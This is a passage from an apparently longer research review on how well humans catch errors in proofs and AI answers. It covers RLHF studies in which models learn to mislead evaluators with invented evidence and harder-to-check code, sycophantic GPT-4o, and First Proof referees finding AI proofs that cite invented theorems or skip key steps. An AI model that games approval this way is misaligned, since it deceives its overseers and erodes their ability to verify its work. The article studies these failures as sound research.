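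Inoue and Minematsu give a partial list of other failed security proofs in authenticated encryption. It includes a design by the US National Security Agency, the schemes EAX-prime and GCM, and several entries in the competition that later selected OCB3. Attackers could break some of these schemes, while others remained secure and only their proofs needed repair. The list shows that OCB2 was not an isolated case, but it cannot be used to calculate an error rate because it omits the proofs that specialists checked and found correct, as well as the number that nobody has checked.

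To estimate the rate, investigators would have to sample published proofs without regard to whether anyone doubted them, and check every step. Some researchers have begun rechecking economics theorems with AI help. Even a thorough recheck would give only a lower bound, because checkers can miss errors too, as Reddi and colleagues did when they repaired Adam's proof.

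## Model answers trained to win human approval

Kingma, Ba and Rogaway were trying to prove true theorems. Nobody rewrote their proofs thousands of times and kept whichever version readers liked best. AI developers do something close to this when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its basic form, the method has three steps:

1. People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two.
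2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements, because asking people about every answer would cost too much.
3. They repeatedly adjust the original model so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), developers still often use RLHF or a variant in which an AI system supplies the feedback. The method depends on people judging answers accurately, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, a the share of correct answers that people approve, and f the share of wrong answers that they approve, which is the false-acceptance rate. Then

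approval = p·a + (1 − p)·f

Developers want training to raise p, but raising f also increases approval. On a hard task, it may be easier to make a wrong answer convincing than to find the right one.

Selecting outputs that reviewers approve, or training a model to produce them, also changes which errors remain. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. Half contain obvious errors that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and half contain subtle errors that they catch 30% of the time. After reviewers discard the answers they catch, 5 with obvious errors and 35 with subtle errors remain. A second group of equally good reviewers would catch about 38% of these 40, compared with 60% of the original 100. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written alignment research to accumulate hard-to-spot errors in the same way.

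### Persuasive wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to win human approval makes people worse at judging its answers. In one task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in a set averaging 34 tests.

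For question answering, the researchers tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own, and this reward matched their verdicts almost as well as the evaluators' verdicts matched one another.

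Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the passages and had three minutes per answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

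| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model's correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. The researchers measured false acceptance only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase in false acceptance. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

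If correctness is treated as constant, the first two rows also indicate which answers received the extra approval. Each additional approval raises the approval rate, but it raises the error rate if the answer is wrong and lowers it if the answer is right. In programming, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. If they had only become more willing to approve, they would have approved more of both, so training had made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

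The evaluators put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on passages in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540). They also became more confident in wrong answers. On passages, they more often called a wrong answer correct with 100% confidence, while on programs the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. The payment scheme discouraged evaluators from answering "unsure", so these confidence levels are not true probabilities.

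Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as starting in favor of one choice and ending in favor of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented afterwards was more convincing. One evaluator accepted an argument with made-up economic figures because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

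After training, the model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

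Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and found that correctness improved and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward, not reinforcement learning itself, had made the models misleading.

### Errors in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code used for training on question answering. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the training program had cut each passage to 482 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, although the passages averaged about 5,000. The language model GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward model never saw the passage at all, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right, whether or not the answers were correct.

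Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward set-up with complete passages, a newer model and time for the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The shortened passages were therefore not the only cause of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors were more persuasive, which is possible even though its accuracy improved.

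*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that cutting texts short is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The set-up is still not typical, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text it has to answer questions about.

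But the flaws affected how the models learned, not how people judged their answers. The evaluators could see the whole passage, and the trained models' wrong answers still fooled them more often. The question-answering results therefore show that persuasive wrong answers can mislead hurried readers, but they provide little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

The programming result is more robust, although the training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is.

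### Training solutions to be easier to check

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to solve grade-school mathematics problems, rewarding only the right final answer. The model solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution judged them more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before the training.

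Kirchner and colleagues then tried to preserve legibility, meaning how easily a reader can check a solution. They repeated the following steps over several rounds:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. Train a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. In its helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In its sneaky role, it earns them for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
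3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start again.

The main evaluation involved 75 contractors and 15,983 judgements. The researchers excluded four of the contractors for doing no better than chance. The contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately as the rounds went on. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and far more of them were correct. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so accepting everything would have scored only 50%, and the improvement means that contractors told correct solutions from incorrect ones more reliably.

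The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The results also depended on the verifier's size. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well, but one ten times smaller than that made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were hard to judge.

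Contractors also seemed to get worse at judging the sneaky solutions in later rounds, as one would expect if the training had removed the obvious mistakes. This evidence is weak because the pilot had ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments.

The method also needs problems with known answers, so that researchers can tell which role a solution fits. Grade-school math problems have known answers, but new research arguments usually do not. Kirchner and colleagues did not test whether legibility learned on easy problems carries over to harder ones.

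### When research confirms a wrong answer

More time doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct.

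Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to research. These participants answered 73% of the questions correctly and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions for the wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

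Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their comments suggest this was because many found nothing that contradicted the answer and took that as support for it. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The research still had some value, since by the end participants had shifted their odds towards GPT-4's answer by a factor about twice as large when it was right as when it was wrong.

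An evaluator who searches for errors and finds none can reasonably become more confident. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and a search exposes 30% of its errors. If the search exposes nothing, the evaluator should become about 81% confident in the answer. But the evaluator would also reject the 30% of wrong answers that the search exposes, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to about 57%. In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose. Participants apparently gave too much weight to a search that found no contradiction, or treated support for part of an answer as support for all of it. The result is based on only 12 wrong answers, so a few questions with misleading material online could have strongly affected it.

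Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could converse with a language model outperformed both people and the model working alone. Bowman's team had suggested that cross-examining the model helped. But in 399 attempts at factual exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and participants who sent none did best. This pattern did not appear for questions about long stories.

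Harder questions probably prompted longer conversations, so this does not show that cross-examination did harm. But the results fit a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer to the rest. A person can outperform the model this way without finding a flaw in its responses. As models improve, people will know better than the model on fewer questions, until the strategy amounts to accepting every answer.

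Other kinds of help have worked better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4–10% more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after advice from a single AI system.

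Several debate experiments compared debate with a single adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which made deferring to the adviser a bad strategy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than a leading model that just gave its best answer.

### How well specialists find the error

Most of these evaluators had little expertise in what they were judging. Specialists do better in some tasks, but they also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They disagreed with 44% of the faulty ratings and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They rarely changed their own ratings in response to the AI's, doing so in 21% of cases where the AI rating was faulty and 17% where it was correct. Rating a video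 is quite different from checking a proof, but this is one of the few studies to measure both detection and false alarms.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) followed ten specialists as they tested an AI system that answers questions about research papers. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check that its full citations were correct. Others found wrong citations by accident. Even careful experts may therefore trust some formal features of an answer without checking them.

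The *FindTheFlaws* datasets allow a more direct test, because experts have recorded what is wrong with each flawed text. Recchia and colleagues assembled five datasets of worked solutions covering medicine, science, mathematics, Python programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban. Researchers can use them to score a judge's reasons as well as the verdict. For some of the datasets, human experts or the best models served as a baseline:

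| Flawed text | Errors identified by experts | Errors identified by the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 26% | 40% |
| Sentences about law | 59% | 82% |
| Sentences about surgery | 85% | 82% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The medical figure comes from a single clinician, and the surgery figure is the majority view of three clinicians on only 39 flawed sentences. A language model graded whether each description matched the recorded error, and its grading may have favored descriptions in the style of other models. The table still shows that a qualified person working alone can miss most of the errors in text from their own field, but for these reasons it can't show how good specialists are in general.

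Experts and models both struggled most with arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. These arguments resemble faulty proofs of true theorems, and rewarding correct verdicts would not discourage them.

### Newer models

Wen and colleagues trained models with only 7 billion parameters, which are far weaker than today's. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later reported a similar conflict between approval and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. In one benchmark, where the model acted as a shopping assistant, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and selectively true statements all became more frequent. But the study did not test whether careful reviewers could find the errors.

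Approval training has also gone wrong in a product. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues distinguish optimising for user feedback, which they say has misled people in real products, from optimising for feedback from paid annotators, which Wen and colleagues meant to study. Users may reward an answer for being pleasant, but developers can instruct annotators to check it and give them more time to do so.

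Stronger models make fewer errors, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier evidence that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. Recchia and colleagues note that in an early test with summaries, people who saw a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people without help. It is unclear whether such help keeps up as answers become harder to criticise.

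No published experiment appears to have compared a current model's answers before and after RLHF by giving specialists hours to check each one. It would have to score the specialists separately on the model's wrong answers. If a model is right 99% of the time, specialists who accept every answer will be 99% accurate without detecting any errors.

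## Expert referees grading AI-written research proofs

Unlike the experiments on approval training, the First Proof project gave specialists hours to check the work of current models. In three rounds in 2026, its organisers, a group of research mathematicians, posed problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research. The proofs were unpublished, so AI systems could not find the answers online.

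### February: ten problems and no referees

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented the first round's ten problems, in fields ranging from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. Each had a human proof of about five pages or less. The organisers posted these proofs in encrypted form, gave everyone about a week to try the problems, and released the proofs on 13 February. Mathematicians discussed the AI-written attempts on a message board, but nobody formally graded them.

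OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) gives five of the resulting proofs a high chance of being correct. OpenAI initially thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct too, a tentative false acceptance that it reversed after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. For some problems, OpenAI's staff picked the best of several attempts, which is a small-scale case of selection on approval.

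Problem 2 is whether a single function W has a certain property for every member of a large family of mathematical objects. The organisers had tried it on two publicly available models, and Paul Nelson, who contributed the problem, explained what went wrong. Some attempts chose a different W for each member of the family, which is a much easier problem with a known solution. In the best attempt, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro chose a suitable W and only had to show that a certain integral was not zero, which it tried to do by making the quantity inside the integral constant. Nelson knew that this could not work, because the quantity typically varies even in the simplest case. He looked for the first statement in the proof that is not true in general, and found it in a supposedly standard existence result.

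Other contributors found errors in a similar way. Problem 4 is about an inequality for polynomials whose roots are all real. The inequality is false for polynomials in general, so any proof must use that the roots are real, and ChatGPT's attempt never did. For problem 8, models tried to smooth a surface made of flat faces by smoothing it near each corner and edge and then joining the pieces. Mohammed Abouzaid could tell that there had to be a gap because the proofs did not discuss whether the pieces fitted together. A careful reading of one proof finally turned up the claim that the regions around the edges can be kept apart from those around the corners, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner.

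These mathematicians knew the strategy was incomplete or could not succeed before they knew which line was wrong. A reader who knew less about the problem would have had to check the proof line by line until a step failed.

Without formal grading, it was unclear how many problems AI systems had solved. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports at least six, while Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports as many as eight, at least partially. According to Moskowitz, the organisers found some of the submissions nearly impossible to vet and could not always tell how much human help a system had received.

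### June: 30 specialists and 39 solutions

The organisers ran the second round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call a model many times to work on a problem and check the results. Each system had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help, and each solution could run to 12 pages. A technical fault left one system without an answer to one problem, so there were 39 solutions in total.

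The contributors suggested referees who were experts in the field of their problem. Thirty took part, three for each problem, and met at Harvard for two days. Two or three of them reviewed each solution without knowing which system had produced it. They gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four grades:

- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining objections are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there are a few errors that an author could readily correct.
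- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but fixing a flaw in how it is carried out would take significant work.
- **Reject:** the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees asked where minor revisions ended and major ones began. The organisers told them to count an error as minor if they would trust a mathematician who knew the field to correct it, without needing to see the correction. They also said that a correct and comprehensible solution should never receive a grade lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. This rule helped keep the quality of the presentation separate from the judgement of the mathematics.

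An editorial board then settled on one grade for each solution. The top two grades counted as a pass.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zürich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Seventeen solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 used an approach that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. Momus had technical trouble during its run, so its result may understate what it can do.

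### Missing steps and citations that prove nothing

Many of the AI-written proofs gave full details for the routine parts but skipped the hardest step. In some cases, the model wrote that the key claim followed from "standard arguments". In others, it cited a paper that did not contain the claim. A referee who judged these proofs by their average level of detail would have overrated them.

All three referees rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8, though they found the writing generally lucid. The solution dealt with the easy material at length but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, citing important works in the field that had nothing to do with the claim.

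The same system's solution to problem 4 relied on an invented theorem. The problem asks for a proof that certain maps between four-dimensional boxes can exist only if the sizes of the boxes satisfy one of two inequalities. ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to this statement and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such result. The rest of the proof followed easily from the invented theorem, so a reader who accepted the citation would have found nothing wrong.

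Problem 3 involves coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the heads have total weight at least p with probability at least p. Moonshot and ChatGPT both based their answers on two lemmas that they attributed to the literature, but neither lemma seems to appear in the works they cited. Referees constructed a counterexample to one of Moonshot's lemmas. They also pointed out that even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would settle a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was an open problem, so ChatGPT had presented an unproved claim as a known result.

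The error in ChatGPT's solution to problem 5 was harder to find. The problem asks whether an equation for a quantity that changes randomly over time can have more than one invariant distribution, meaning a probability distribution that the system keeps if it starts with it. ChatGPT already had one invariant distribution and needed to rule out a second. It cited a result as if it held for every starting state, when it holds only for almost every one. The exceptions have probability zero under the known distribution, but a second distribution could put all its probability on them. Ruling that out was the central difficulty, and ChatGPT skipped it by misquoting the result.

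All three referees rejected this solution, but the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint the error. The cited result was real, and the change from "almost everywhere" to "everywhere" is easy to miss. The error was an unmet condition, as in the published proofs of Adam and OCB2.

Referees flagged a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation in at least 12 of the 39 solutions. Citations make an argument look rigorous, but a reader can check them only by looking up the source, which even specialists may neglect to do. Some solutions also lacked citations they needed. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 2 followed a recent paper almost line by line in places, down to the diagram labels, without citing it. The answer still passed because its mathematics was correct.

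Good writing was a poor guide to whether a proof was correct. Moonshot's solution to problem 6 was essentially flawless, but one referee found it quite difficult to check line by line. ProofCouncil's correct solution to problem 1 included an overview of its strategy that a referee called misleading or simply false. Someone who skimmed these proofs and ChatGPT's unsound answer to problem 8 might well have preferred ChatGPT's.

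### What the referees had in their favour

Abouzaid told Moskowitz that one of the round's main findings was how hard it is to check such solutions. Some correct ones took hours to decipher. The 30 referees wrote 100 reports. If they worked eight hours a day for two days, they had a little under five hours per report, or about 36 seconds per line for a 12-page solution with 40 lines to a page. That pace is fairly ordinary for refereeing in mathematics.

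The referees were unusually well matched to the problems. Journal editors often have to settle for a referee from a neighbouring speciality, but these referees came from lists drawn up by people who had just solved the problem. One referee of problem 2 was evidently the author of the paper that several solutions had copied without credit. Such expertise is especially useful for catching false citations, because someone who knows the literature can often tell that a supposed result is too good to be true.

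Unlike referees of new research, these referees also had a solution known to be correct. In their reports they often compare an AI-written proof with the human one, so at least some of them had read the human proof. Two of the rejected solutions, both by Momus, argued for the opposite of the known answer, so the referees knew there was an error before they found it. The human proof also showed them where the difficulty lay, and so which step to read most closely.

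Each referee could also compare several attempts at the same problem and ask the other referees for clarification. Sometimes a quick test was enough to find an error. For example, Momus's solution to problem 4 began with two inequalities about the sizes of boxes. Scaling all the boxes by a factor of c multiplies the left-hand sides by c⁴ and the right-hand sides by c⁵, so the inequalities cannot hold at every scale.

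Nobody measured how much each of these advantages contributed. The organisers could have done so by withholding the human proof from some referees, or by giving some solutions to mathematicians from neighbouring fields. The February comments suggest that knowing the answer matters a great deal, but the people who made them were also the leading experts on their own problems.

### October: a penalty for wrong proofs

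In June, wrong proofs carried no penalty. According to First Proof (2026), the organisers introduced negative scores in the third round to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Thirty referees met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October to grade solutions to ten new problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, which referees previously had to combine in one grade.

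Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, and a missing solution scored zero.

| System | Main models used | Solutions submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 10 | 9 |
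| GPT-6 Astra | Itself | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Siege, a set of instructions and tools from Anthropic for writing proofs, abstained on five problems, which the scoring gave it a reason to do. If a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, a proof that the system estimates is correct with probability q has an expected score of 2q − 1. This is above zero only if q is above 50%, so submitting nothing is better when the estimate is lower than that.

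A system that withholds doubtful proofs helps referees, who cannot accept an unsound proof they never receive. But this works only if the system can identify its doubtful proofs, and two of the five solutions that Siege submitted still scored below 0.5. Siege may also have declined problems too readily, since each one it declined was solved by at least one other system.

OpenAI's model went from five passes in June to seven correct solutions, and ProofCouncil went from six to nine, although the problems and the grading were different. Writing and citations were weaker. First Proof reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, so some of its correct proofs must have been badly written.

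### How far referees agreed

Nobody planted errors in the First Proof solutions, so there is no complete list of errors to score the referees against. Agreement between referees offers some indirect evidence of their accuracy. For June, Jiang and colleagues list all 100 recommendations. The referees gave the same grade to 30 of the 39 solutions and agreed on whether to pass 38 of them. The editors' summaries differ slightly from this list, and using them would raise the number of solutions with matching grades to 32.

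Across all pairs of referees who read the same solution, the two agreed on whether to pass or fail it 98% of the time. About 44% of the recommendations were passes, so referees choosing at random in those proportions would have agreed 51% of the time. Correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of about 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the mathematics conference that Geist and colleagues analysed, where referees also judged how interesting the papers were.

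Some of this agreement took little skill. At least five of the 19 rejected solutions openly stated that they were incomplete, and anyone who knew the right answer could easily reject the two that argued for the wrong one. The referees were also in the same building and could discuss the mathematics, although the organisers told them to reach their own verdicts.

When referees disagreed about a serious flaw, they usually disagreed about how serious it was. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 relied on a claim supposedly established in the literature, but one of the two works it cited proves only a special case, and the other is irrelevant. The referees noticed the gap and spent a long time trying to fill it. They thought the claim was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Two recommended major revisions, the third recommended rejection, and the editors rejected the solution.

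Referees disagreed about whether a solution should pass in only one case, Moonshot's answer to problem 7. Two asked for minor revisions and one for major revisions. The editors settled on minor revisions. They reported that the arguments were correct but that the solution was far too long and never defined a term it used throughout.

The referees agreed much less about small errors. At least one referee recorded a minor mathematical error or gap in nine of the solutions, but all the referees did so for only one of the nine. Of the 24 reports on these solutions, 11 (46%) mentioned such an error. This probably overestimates the detection rate for small errors, because it leaves out solutions whose small errors every referee missed. If each referee independently had a 46% chance of noticing an error, two referees would both miss it 29% of the time, and three would all miss it 16% of the time.

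That calculation assumes that the referees who recorded nothing missed the error, but some may have seen it and thought it too trivial to mention. Four of the nine solutions were answers to problem 7, where a single strict referee could have caused much of the disagreement. Serious errors should be easier to notice than small ones, but an argument can fail because of a detail that looks small, as one did when "almost everywhere" was changed to "everywhere".

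The First Proof referees caught many serious flaws, including some that would have misled a less specialised reader. But nobody knows how many they missed, and the 17 solutions that passed in June could contain undetected errors. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used the June reports to test automatic verifiers, but its answer key cannot include errors that the referees overlooked.

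### Five thousand competition proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains far more judgements, on easier problems. Six AI models wrote 5,062 proofs for 1,010 competition problems, about 84% of them at high-school level. The thirteen judges had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or been finalists in their country's selection for it. They marked the proofs as correct or incorrect and gave a reason for each judgement.

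The judges did not know which model had written a proof, and could consult an official solution when there was one. Written guidelines specified how many omissions a correct proof could contain. Judges could also decline to grade a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, so the hardest proofs to check may be missing from the results. They accepted 43% of the proofs.

After several hundred proofs, the researchers began giving the judges AI-written summaries that pointed out possible gaps but gave no verdict. The judges said these made them faster and better at finding errors. The researchers worried that the summaries might bias the judges towards the verdicts of o4-mini, which wrote them, but found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with it. That check does not show whether the judges became less likely to notice errors that the summaries left out.

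The judges checked the reasoning as well as the final answer. For one set of problems with known answers, the researchers kept only proofs that reached the right answer, and the judges still rejected some of them. Requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Dekoninck and colleagues describe an AI judge with an accuracy of 90.8% as being on a par with people. The human figure behind this comparison is 90.4%, but it does not measure how often people were right. Two judges independently graded about a tenth of the proofs, and 90.4% is how often they reached the same verdict. If each judge is wrong with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

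0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%, so under these assumptions each judge would be right about 95% of the time.

The false acceptance rate could be higher than 5%. According to Dekoninck and colleagues, most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. If all of them arose this way, and 57% of the double-graded proofs were wrong, each judge would have accepted about 9% of the wrong proofs.

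It is also doubtful that the judges' mistakes are independent, because an error that is hard for one judge to see is probably hard for another. Suppose that 5% of the proofs contained an error so well hidden that both judges always missed it, and that their other mistakes were independent. Agreement of 90.4% would then mean that each judge was wrong about 10% of the time, twice the original estimate. We cannot tell from the agreement rate which estimate is closer to the truth.

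## Hundreds of AI-written manuscripts and the use of proof checkers

The First Proof organisers needed 30 specialists to grade 39 AI-written solutions in June. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that reported progress on 372 open mathematics problems. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers on computer science and related fields, quotes the project's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Unformalised results are those without a version that a proof assistant can check.

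*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI says the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

### Corrections so far

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a 12 November post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about the proof assistant Lean, still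 reported three withdrawals.

If each repair concerned a different manuscript, 17 of the 722 papers (2.4%) were corrected within four days. The share with errors is probably higher, since few people could have read most of the papers closely by then. But some of the repairs may have been small, so 2.4% does not estimate the share of unsound papers.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence that such code prevents errors. A single error caused all three withdrawals, and because about 55% of all the papers lacked Lean code, that error would more likely than not have been in one of them even if the code made no difference. Comparing the 14 repaired proofs with and without Lean code would be more informative.

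### How a proof assistant works

An author gives a proof assistant a statement and a proof, both in a formal language. In Lean, the fact that two even numbers have an even sum could look like this:

```
theorem even_sum (a b k m : Nat)
    (ha : a = 2 * k) (hb : b = 2 * m) :
    a + b = 2 * (k + m) := by
  rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]
```

The first two lines introduce four natural numbers and two assumptions, that a is 2k and b is 2m. The third line is the conclusion, and the fourth is the proof. It instructs Lean to rewrite the conclusion in three steps:

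1. Replacing a with 2k gives 2k + b = 2(k + m).
2. Replacing b with 2m gives 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
3. Multiplying out the bracket gives 2k + 2m = 2k + 2m, which Lean accepts because both sides are the same.

If the author leaves out the second step, Lean stops with an error and shows the equation that still needs a proof. If the conclusion contains a sign error, such as a + b = 2(k − m), no proof will work, because the equation is false when k and m are both 1.

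Lean turns these instructions into a complete proof in which every step applies a basic rule of logic. A small program called the kernel then checks each step. The rest of the software can be complicated because the kernel still checks every proof it produces. The kernel can also have bugs, and in 2026 Lean's developers published an account of one that affected its soundness. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, points out that users can also export proofs and have them checked independently.

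Authors rarely start from the axioms because they can use theorems from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). To use one of these theorems, an author must show that its conditions hold. Lean would therefore have rejected the invented theorems, skipped steps and misquoted results in the First Proof solutions. Lean lets authors declare unproved statements as axioms, but users can list the axioms that a proof depends on.

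A referee who has a machine-checked proof no longer needs to check or even understand its inferences. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze still had small doubts about one of his own proofs and challenged others to formalise it. Johan Commelin led a team that verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections, though they did not fully understand it.

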